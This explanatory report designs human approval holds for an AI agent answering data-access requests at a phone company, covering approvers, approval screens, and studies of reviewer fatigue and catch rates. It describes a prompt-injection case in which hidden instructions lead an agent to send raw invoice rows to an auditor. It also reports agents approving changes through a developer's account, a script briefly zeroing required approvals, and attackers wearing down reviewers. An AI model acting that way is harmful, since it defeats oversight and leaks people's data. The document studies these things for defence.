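| Alert the approvers | At once | At once, by phone |
| Send a reminder | Day 2 | 20 minutes |
| Pass to a backup approver | Day 5 | 1 hour |
| Alert the head of privacy | Day 10 | 2 hours |
| Prepare an explanation for the requester | Day 25 | 6 hours |

The last step does not always buy more time, since an approver's holiday is no ground for extending the GDPR deadline.

### Releasing the clean part

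If a flag concerns one part of a file, the company can often send the rest. Under the procedure in Commvault's *Reviewing Documents for End-User Subject Access Requests*, the reviewer sees which personal data the software found in each document, chooses what to black out, and accepts or declines the document. Reviewers must add a comment when they decline one.

At the phone company, the server would split the payload in two. The customer's own calls would go in one payload, with its own fingerprint and approval, while the disputed note about her sister would stay on hold in the other. The approver has to review the first payload again after the split, because removed information can leave traces. For example, a call list with blacked-out rows still shows when the flatmate made calls.

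Releasing part of a file and holding the rest is safe only if the flag concerns the file's content. If the company doubts who is asking or whether the agent matched the right account, that doubt applies to every part of the file, so the server should hold all of it. The approver should also compare each new part with what the requester already has. For example, if someone removed rows from a list of calls sent in April, a full list sent in May could reveal them.

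### Urgent requests

The server should sort the queue by deadline, so that urgent requests move up without skipping any checks. If one person reviews the 28 flagged drafts in order of arrival and spends ten minutes on each, the last one waits four and a half hours, which is more than half the time allowed for an emergency police order.

Delay can do more harm than a privacy mistake. If police are looking for a missing child, an hour spent reviewing a flag about unusual volume may be too long. The policy's two approvers should be able to release a payload despite an open flag of that kind, as long as both agree and they record a reason. The ban on releases to unverified requesters still applies.

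### Refused requests that come back

After a refusal, the agent may submit a slightly different draft, or an impostor may write again from another address. The fingerprint can't link the new attempt to the refused one, because changing even a comma changes the fingerprint. If each approver independently catches half of the wrong drafts, and the same wrong draft goes to three of them in turn without any record of earlier refusals, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

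The server should therefore search for earlier refusals by account, type of data and period. It should not rely on the requester's email address, which an impostor can easily change. If the server finds a match, it flags the new case, links to the reason for the earlier refusal and sends the draft to whoever made that refusal or to someone more senior. It can also limit the agent to, say, two new drafts per case before an employee takes over.

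The server should not refuse the new request automatically. The customer may have fixed the problem, for example by proving her identity, in which case she is entitled to her data.

### Limits and costs of holding

A hold blocks a release until someone approves it, even if software crashes or an approver forgets a case. With a fingerprint, it also stops an edited file from going out under an old approval. It cannot stop a wrong release that an approver has agreed to, or affect data the agent has already entered into another company's tool.

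Holding also creates a new collection of sensitive files. The average number of waiting payloads is the number that arrive per day multiplied by the average wait in days. With 200 drafts a day and a wait of half a day, the phone company would have about 100 customer files waiting at any time. A two-day wait would raise this to 400. The company should encrypt the files, limit who can open them, and delete refused and expired payloads once it no longer needs them for a complaint or an audit. It can still keep a record of each decision.

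Holding a release makes customers wait, and the company must pay for backup approvers and night cover as well as review time. Arcjet advises companies to hold only a few kinds of action, because a queue that nobody has time to clear is "worse than no gate at all". If unanswered payloads expire, a neglected queue will not release data, but the company will miss deadlines. The greater danger is that staff clear the backlog by approving drafts without reading them. If the queue grows for several days in a row, the company should slow the agent down or add approvers before staff start doing this.

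## Choosing the approver and what the approver sees

A hold ends when someone approves the payload, so the company needs to choose that person carefully and show them enough to notice a mistake.

### Why one named person

If the approval log names Dana Reed, the phone company can ask her what she checked when a customer complains in June about a file she received in March. If everyone in the privacy team approves drafts through a shared account called "privacy", the log doesn't identify the reviewer, and nobody can explain what that person checked. Each team member may also have assumed that a colleague had read the file. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, requires an identifiable person to authorise high-risk decisions, because software can restrict an agent but cannot take over responsibility for the agent's actions.

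A team can still share the work. The server can assign each draft to one member, who decides under her own login.

An approver's review is only a token gesture if the approver has no authority to refuse, according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's privacy regulator, the AEPD. But formal authority may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Polish job centres decided how much support each unemployed person received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions.

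A team leader at the phone company could have the same effect by asking Reed to justify every refusal but never an approval. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends putting the power to override in the reviewer's task description and letting reviewers halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. Reed could then stop the agent if she found three wrong account matches in one morning.

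The approver also has to understand the kind of case she is reviewing. Someone who knows the billing system will recognise a family plan, but may not know that a prosecutor alone cannot order the release of message contents. Police orders should go to people trained to read them.

### Who should not approve

Under separation of duties, the employee who instructed the agent may not approve its draft. If she gave it the account number of the wrong Maria Lopez, she will expect to see that account in the file. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may use, bars even senior reviewers from approving versions they wrote, and the server enforces this rule.

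The server should also pick the approver, or the employee could send all her drafts to a friend who never looks closely. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces part of a US government security standard, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, which covers another part of the standard, says that people who manage access should not also manage audit functions. So whoever appoints approvers at the phone company should not be able to edit the approval log.

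An approver may have a personal conflict of interest, for example when a draft contains his former wife's new address. The server can block cases that involve an approver's own account or household, but it has no record of the people he used to live with. Approvers have to report such cases themselves and pass them on, preferably before they open the file.

Performance targets can also create a conflict. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. It also describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The phone company should not pay approvers by the number of files they release or have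 them report to a manager whose bonus depends on fast replies.

### Deputies and second approvers

If Reed has no deputy, she may give a colleague her password before she goes on holiday, and the log will then attribute the colleague's decisions to her. Deputies need their own logins and the same training and authority as the approver.

Releases that need two approvers are harder to staff. AWS's Multi-party approval service blocks certain sensitive operations in a company's cloud account until enough members of a team agree. According to AWS re:Post, a team must have at least three approvers, and at least two must approve. If each approver is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, adding a third person to a team of two raises the chance that at least two are available from 81% to 97%.

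Since March 2026, administrators have been able to send test requests to check whether approvers still respond, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). The phone company could test its night approvers every month. Otherwise, it might not learn that a deputy has changed her number until an emergency police order arrives.

The EDPS describes two ways to use a second approver. In a sequential review, the second approver checks the first approver's decision. In a parallel review, each approver decides without knowing the other's decision. Parallel review suits emergency orders because both people work at the same time, and neither can rely on the other to have read the file.

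The value of the extra review depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose that 20 of the phone company's daily drafts need two approvers, that one of the 20 is wrong, and that each approver independently catches half of the wrong drafts. On average, one approver would let a wrong release through every two days and two would let one through every four days, so the second approver prevents one wrong release every four days. At five minutes a draft, she spends 100 minutes a day, or 6 hours 40 minutes for each wrong release she prevents. That is a good use of time for phone locations but hard to justify for billing addresses. She may prevent fewer wrong releases than this, because two people who look at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake.

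EU law requires a second person in a few cases. According to the Council of Europe, the AI Act generally forbids acting on a biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It allows exceptions for police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law. Under the US standard, organisations should also weigh the risk of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. For emergency orders, a third person on call reduces that risk and keeps the second review.

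The company also has to decide what happens when approvers disagree. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, if a five-person approval team needs three approvals, the operation goes ahead after the third, even if the other two people have not looked at the request yet. For customer data, a single refusal should keep the payload on hold. The EDPS recommends a documented way to settle disagreements, involving senior management if necessary.

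### Collecting the approval from the person

An approval under someone's name does not prove that the person gave it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. The company's AI agents worked through the developers' accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's changes. From October 3, 2026, every change to the main version of the product needed approval from an account other than its author's.

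All 263 changes made in the next two weeks, apart from automated software updates, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, and he kept no record of which were his.

The same account could also change the rule. In late September, before the company enforced the rule continuously, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. This comes from one small team's report on its own work, and its agents were handling code. But the phone company would have the same problem if its agent ran under Reed's login.

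Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and reserving approval credentials for people. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, also requires that an agent's credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change. A separate identity is not enough by itself, because on GitHub an agent with permission to propose a change can also submit a review. The server therefore has to count only approvals from people on its list.

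Confirmation through the agent's own client, the program that connects the agent to its tools, is not enough to approve a release of customer data. Docker sells a gateway that can pause a tool call and send a confirmation request to the client that made it. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, this "doesn't create administrator approval or separation of duties". The person at the client is usually the one who gave the agent its task, and a client that runs without a person can answer the request itself. The request also omits the raw arguments of the call, so an approver could not check the recipient or the file. Docker's confirmation can still stop an employee's agent from doing something the employee did not intend.

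The gateway uses elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question during a task. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the official description of the feature, describes two modes. In form mode, the answer passes through the client. In URL mode, the client shows a link, and the person answers on a web page that the client cannot read. An "accept" from the client in URL mode means only that the person agreed to open the link. A server that treated this response as approval could release a file that nobody had looked at.

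URL mode keeps the answer away from the agent, but the link still goes to whoever is using the client. For an independent review, the server should contact the approver directly. AWS does this by emailing the approvers, who log in to a separate portal to decide. With this setup, the phone company's agent could only check whether the draft was still on hold.

Reed should also prove her identity again when she approves. Her morning login does not show who clicked the button at 3 p.m., and a program running in her browser could use the same session. Since February 2026, AWS has emailed approvers a six-digit code for each vote, which they must enter within ten minutes (AWS, 2026). The code is meant to stop administrators from resetting an approver's password and voting as that approver.

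However, an agent that can read Reed's mailbox could read the code too. A physical security key that she has to touch is safer and probably faster. If a code takes 20 seconds to fetch and type, 200 approvals would take 67 minutes a day. Approval by phone call is riskier because software can imitate voices. Pindrop, a voice-security company, has urged NIST to treat human approvals as events that need their own identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *Idenfy launches MCP server to bring live API docs into AI assistants*. Pindrop sells such checks, but the risk is real for an approver woken at 3 a.m.

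### What the screen has to show

Suppose Reed now receives the second draft in case 4510, in which the agent added the missing week of March but also included the flatmate's calls.

| What the screen shows | Case 4510, draft 2 | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request, in the customer's words | "Please send me the March calls for my own number" | The agent misread the request |
| The proof of identity | She logged in again at 9:40 | An impostor is asking |
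| The exact payload | The file as she would receive it, with 155 calls | The file differs from the agent's summary |
| The recipient | The email address on her account, unchanged since 2023 | Someone has redirected the file |
| The reason for any flag | She requested one line, and the file covers two | A specific error that a program has found |
| The source of each item | 109 calls from line A and 46 from line B | Data from the wrong person or account |
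| What is missing | No record of who uses line B | An unanswered question that looks like a passed check |

The server should fill in the approval screen from the frozen payload and the company's own records, not from the agent's description. It should also show anything a normal preview would hide, such as a second sheet in a spreadsheet.

Reed also needs a link to the original account record. The two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One of them had agents read the code and draft the review, and checked their findings before posting it. Manji points out that a person who checks only what an agent found may miss the same problems the agent did.

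The EDPS suggests displaying the system's confidence in each result. This could mislead an approver, because the agent may assign high confidence to a match with the wrong customer named Maria Lopez. Showing which details matched and whether another customer shares them is more useful.

The screen should let Reed approve a request, refuse it, or send it back for changes, but not approve it with a condition. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals and both changes went through without the fix. If Reed typed "fine once you remove line B" next to an approval, the server would send all 155 calls.

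### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden release

The source of each item matters most when every step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

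The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse. To find the violation, the reviewer has to connect the file to the raw rows and the raw rows to the original restriction.

The same thing could happen at the phone company without an attacker. An agent might read both lines on an account to work out which belongs to the customer, save all the calls in a working file, and write the reply from that file. The company permits each step, but the reply would contain the flatmate's calls.

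Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen designed for such cases. Behind it, a monitor records every tool call and tracks what the agent used to make each file. It does not rely on the agent's account of its work. Each new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …

If the working file came from lines A and B, any reply built from it lists both lines as sources, whatever the agent names it. The rule is deliberately cautious. If the agent removed line B's calls before writing the reply, the ledger would still list line B, and Reed would have to check the file. The phone company could avoid many of these false alarms by having an ordinary program separate the lines, so that the server can treat the result as containing only line A.

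Before each release, the monitor compares the file's sources with the user's restrictions. It classifies the release as allowed, as a violation, or, if the monitor's records are incomplete, as unknown. The approver does not see this classification. Her screen shows the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and a short statement connecting them, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She can open the recorded steps behind the statement and judge for herself.

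### How people decided with four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total) about actions proposed by agents that handled email, documents or purchasing. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's restrictions. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the exact arguments, and a third also showed the original instruction and a full chronological log. The ledger, the fourth screen, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence.

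| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is somewhat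 stronger. The estimated saving is about 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

People also rejected more legitimate actions as they saw more information. If the study's rates applied to the phone company's 200 drafts, approvers with the plain prompt would let through 5.5 of the 10 wrong drafts and refuse 16 of the 190 good ones. With the ledger, they would let through 2.4 and refuse 27. Approvers with the ledger would stop about three more wrong releases a day, but eleven more customers would wait while someone reworked a correct reply. Reading time would rise from 54 minutes to 1 hour 51 minutes.

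The ledger did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions whether they saw the ledger or the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram.

The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media communities, so trained approvers might do better. But half of the study's proposals were bad, compared with only one in 20 at the phone company, and that probably kept the volunteers alert. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they did not preregister it by publicly committing to it before they collected the data. They also did not test what happens when the ledger's statement is wrong. An approver might trust a confident but false statement more than she would trust a log.

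Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without human reviewers. It caught 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions and classified two more as unknown. When it could not use the links between files, it caught 60% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%.

They then let the monitor block actions by two small AI models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Without blocking, the models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. With blocking, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These results depend on complete records. When the monitor received only some of the tool calls, it caught only 64% of violations spread over several steps, and when it blocked every unknown case, the models completed only 77% of legitimate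 tasks. At the phone company, one old billing tool that does not log its output could have this effect.

### Limiting what the approver can see

Each person who reviews a file could misuse or leak it. At 200 drafts a day, approvers would open 50,000 customer files in 250 working days. If employees used to answer these requests by hand, they already saw the data, but a second approver for the most sensitive files still adds another reader.

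The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need, but masking can make errors harder to find. If the server hid which line each call came from, Reed could not tell that 46 of the calls belonged to someone else. She rarely needs to know whom the customer called, so the server can hide most digits of those numbers and reveal one when she clicks on it. Hiding the customer's new address is riskier, since Reed may be the only person who notices that the customer's former husband has the same address.

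The server can log every field that Reed reveals and prevent her from downloading the file. But she still has to read the unmasked text of any message or note she approves, because a harmful detail could be in any sentence. For those releases, the company can reduce exposure only by using fewer approvers, which makes each one harder to replace.

### Whether naming the approver shifts the blame

Naming Reed also gives the company someone to blame. The EDPS has asked whether requirements for human oversight move responsibility from a system and its provider to the person who operates it. It notes that people often blame plane crashes on "pilot error" when bad training, confusing controls or pressure from the airline contributed. Reed could be blamed in the same way if she had two minutes for each draft and a manager who disliked refusals.

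A shared account would make the decision harder to trace without giving Reed the time and authority she lacks, and the company could still blame the whole team. A record in her name can protect her if it includes what she saw. If the screen labelled both phone lines as the customer's, the log would show that she approved releasing the flatmate's call records because the billing data was wrong.

The EDPS recommends that failures lead to an analysis of their causes, "not scapegoating". After a wrong release, the phone company should examine the screen, the agent's earlier steps and Reed's workload before it judges her decision. The incident report should also name whoever set that workload, such as a manager who doubled the number of drafts per shift and refused to add a deputy.

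## How well reviewers catch wrong releases, and how much to give them

Dana Reed can approve a wrong draft even when she has a clear screen, a trained deputy and full authority to refuse. Her catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that she stops. Researchers have measured catch rates mostly in other work, such as programming and medicine, so the phone company has to judge how far each result applies to customer records.

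### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. As they worked, a coding agent asked their permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

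Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share blocked by the automated check stayed about the same throughout the session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages for testers come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

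In real use, Claude Code users rejected 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. This suggests that people engage more with a whole proposal than with one step of it, which is a reason to have Reed review one complete payload instead of approving the lookup, the draft and the attachment separately. The gap doesn't show how many more errors users caught, because most single prompts are probably harmless and a user may reject a sensible plan simply because she wants something else.

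The 13.6% is a poor forecast of Reed's catch rate. The testers were doing coding tasks that each prompt interrupted, whereas reviewing drafts is Reed's job. They also worked in a test environment, so a mistake could not damage their own projects. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a file about the wrong Maria Lopez looks normal.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. Willison (2026), a software blogger, wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results in the same announcement. The tester experiment needs independent confirmation just as much.

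Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

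### Approving more and commenting less

Reviewers may also become more likely to approve over a period of months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. They compared the early and late halves of each person's reviews, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

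Yu and colleagues checked some innocent explanations for the rise in approval rates. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust.

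The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, the reviewers were right to approve more of it. The study therefore shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they missed more errors.

If Reed's approval rate rose from 90% to 97% over six months, the phone company couldn't tell from the rate whether the agent had improved or she had stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. A high approval rate is therefore a bad reason to exempt a kind of release from review.

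Some overloaded reviewers stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Reed cannot switch off the hold, but a "select all and approve" button would have the same effect. The server should accept only one approval at a time, from a screen that shows the payload being approved.

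### Reviewing replies and personal data

Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients do a job much closer to Reed's. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range gives the number who missed each error, 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each one.

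These physicians were reading finished replies in their own field and still missed most of the errors. But 20 is a small sample, and spotting a medical error can take knowledge that isn't on the screen. Reed, however, can find many wrong releases by comparing two lines on her screen, such as the requested phone number and the number in the file.

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice personal data in an AI's draft. In the study, 300 people wrote a message, such as a reply to a friend about a job, then compared it with an AI draft that disclosed sensitive information. The AI's draft about the job, for example, disclosed another candidate's traumatic experience. Of the participants, 48% preferred the AI's draft or thought both were good.

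Afterwards, participants rated how harmful each disclosure was. Their own drafts had disclosed an average of 15.7% of the items they considered harmful. The drafts they accepted disclosed 55% if "both are good" counts as accepting the AI's draft, or 38.4% if only a clear preference for it counts. Many participants had judged the drafts by tone and wording, and only 28% of all participants both rejected the AI's draft and gave privacy as a reason.

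The participants were ordinary people, the drafts came from older models, and nobody mentioned privacy to the participants until after they had chosen. The researchers had also picked only drafts that leaked. Reed knows that privacy is her job, so she should do better, but a polite, well-organised reply could still distract her in the same way. The screen should show her the recipient and the sources of the data before it shows the agent's draft.

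Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had reason to expect them, and a clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what she remembers. Reed has neither advantage. Omissions were particularly hard to spot in simulations, so a reviewer at the phone company may not notice if the agent leaves out a week of calls that the customer is entitled to.

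*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials of AI-drafted replies to real patients, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. They were clearly doing more than clicking "approve", but a reviewer can improve a reply's wording and still miss a wrong fact.

### Letting people write the rules

Settling some decisions in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of doing this with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach: actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages during an airport trip.

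One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the person to decide. Members of the last group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
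| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustments, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan assigned the first recruits at random but later added people only to the rule-writing group. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap was 25 points.

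The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They still got prompts during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach. For private data, a "never" rule would have stopped every overreach action without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan cannot explain why the people who set rules approved more at the prompts. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

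The phone company's rules come from staff who can study several thousand past cases, so the result is weak evidence about how good those rules will be. It is better evidence about the people who review the cases the rules pass on. The reviewing model had sent all seven overreach actions to its group, and people approved 46% of them anyway. If the company is sure that a kind of release is wrong, the server should refuse it rather than hold it for Reed, because she might approve it.

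Participants in all three groups also felt equally in control, so the company should not rely on asking its approvers whether the review process works.

### When more review lets more errors through

A company that sends more drafts to Reed may get less protection if each one reduces her attention to the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, *C*, and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, reliability is

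*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Each review beyond *C* lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews, 80% at the 60th and 20% from the 90th on.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 labelled actions of coding agents. The system let dangerous actions through by itself when it sent few to the reviewer, and the tired reviewer approved dangerous ones when it sent them all. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 10, the figures were 56% and 69%.

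An attacker can exploit this. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent most harmless actions for review approved a malicious action 40% of the time when it followed 50 harmless ones. A system that sent only about a quarter of the harmless actions for review still stopped the attack after 50, though the attack eventually succeeded after a longer run of harmless actions. An impostor could try the same thing at the phone company by sending dozens of simple requests from different addresses before a forged police order.

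Turan assumed the formula for fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the company can't use the simulation to work out how many drafts are too many. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a separate simulation in which the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed amount of fatigue. In that simulation, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the important ones.

### Three designs for the phone company

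Suppose ten of the phone company's 200 daily drafts are wrong, and its flags mark 28 drafts, including nine of the ten wrong ones. Suppose also that a quick review takes 3 minutes and catches 50% of errors, and a close review takes 10 minutes and catches 80%. Both catch rates are plausible but uncertain. Volunteers who tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger and three other approval screens stopped between 45% and 76% of unsafe actions, while the doctors and the coding testers did much worse.

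| Design | Wrong releases a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Quick review of all 200 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 200 × 3 = 600 minutes |
| Close review of the 28 flagged drafts, no review of the rest | 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8 | 28 × 10 = 280 minutes |
| Close review of the 28 and quick review of the other 172 | 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3 | 280 + 516 = 796 minutes |

Close review of the flagged drafts is the best use of time. It prevents 7.2 wrong releases in 280 minutes, or one every 39 minutes. Adding quick review of the other 172 drafts prevents only another half a wrong release a day, or one for about every 17 hours of work. A manager who looked only at this table would probably stop reviewing unflagged drafts.

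Reviewing only flagged drafts would be risky because the result depends on the flags catching 90% of wrong drafts, and the company doesn't know whether they do. If the flags catch a share *f* of wrong drafts, this option lets out 10 − 8*f* wrong releases a day. Quick review of every draft lets out 5 regardless of *f*, so reviewing only flagged drafts is worse if *f* is below 62.5%. If the flags catch half the wrong drafts, reviewing only those flagged lets out 6 wrong releases a day, compared with 3.5 for close review of flagged drafts and quick review of the rest.

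Company policy also requires a person to approve every release, so reviewing only flagged drafts would violate it. The 17 hours therefore go partly to guarding against bad flags and partly to having someone who can answer for each release.

### How fatigue changes the ranking

The table's figures depend on approvers giving the 200th draft as much attention as the first. Suppose instead that two approvers, each with a capacity of 50 drafts, split the drafts equally and tire according to Turan's formula. The formula now gives the share of an approver's normal catch rate that remains as she tires.

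An approver who reviews 100 drafts keeps 75.6% of her normal catch rate on average. If only flagged drafts need review, each approver gets 14 and does not tire.

| Design | Wrong releases without fatigue | Wrong releases with fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Quick review of all 200 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Close review of flagged drafts only | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Close and quick review, in order of arrival | 2.3 | 4.2 |
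| Close and quick review, flagged drafts first | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Reviewing all drafts in order of arrival now lets out more wrong releases than reviewing only the flagged ones, because approvers reach many flagged drafts after 50 or more routine ones, when they are tired. If approvers keep an average share *m* of their normal catch rate, reviewing all drafts lets out 10 − 7.7*m* wrong releases. Even mild fatigue can make this worse than reviewing only the flagged drafts, since that happens once *m* falls below about 93.5%.

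If the approvers review the flagged drafts first, reviewing everything is again the better option. They are then tired only for the 172 unflagged drafts, which contain one wrong release. The company can do this for free by having the server sort the queue each morning, with urgent police orders first, then flagged drafts, then the rest.

These results depend on an invented capacity, and counting drafts ignores that close reviews are more tiring than quick ones. The decline was steeper among Anthropic's testers, whose refusal rate after 50 prompts was less than a third of their early rate. If approvers tire that fast, the order of the queue matters even more.

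### Reducing the load

The company can first send Reed fewer drafts. If letting customers look up simple billing details on their account pages removes 80 support questions a day, two approvers will each have 60 drafts a day instead of 100. Under the same formula, they keep 98% of their normal catch rate. The evidence from human reviewers is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when they had fewer prompts. Yan's session took only about two minutes of decisions, too short to tire anyone.

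A limit per shift is simpler to enforce. With four approvers reviewing 50 drafts each, nobody exceeds the assumed capacity, and wrong releases fall from 4.2 to 2.3 even if drafts are reviewed in order of arrival. The total review time stays at 796 minutes, or about three hours and 20 minutes per approver. The company needs more trained people, but they can do other work for the rest of the day. The server should stop assigning drafts to anyone who reaches the limit, or everyone will exceed it on a busy afternoon.

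None of the studies above tested a limit, so the company has to find the right one itself. It could start with 50 and compare catch rates early and late in the shift. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates over time alongside later defects, but they did not test these ideas. Inspecting long runs seems awkward when 95% of drafts are good, since an attentive reviewer will often approve 20 in a row.

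To compare catch rates, the company can plant drafts with deliberate errors in the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The errors should resemble real ones, such as including a flatmate's calls or confusing customers with similar names, because obvious errors would overstate the catch rate. The server must refuse to release a planted draft even if someone approves it. With two planted drafts a day, the company has 100 results after 50 working days. If approvers caught 60 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

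Planted drafts may also keep approvers alert, because they know that an error could appear at any time, but the studies here don't test this. Planted drafts could do harm if managers used the results to punish people. An approver who feared for her job might refuse dozens of good drafts to avoid missing a planted one.

### An automated check before the person

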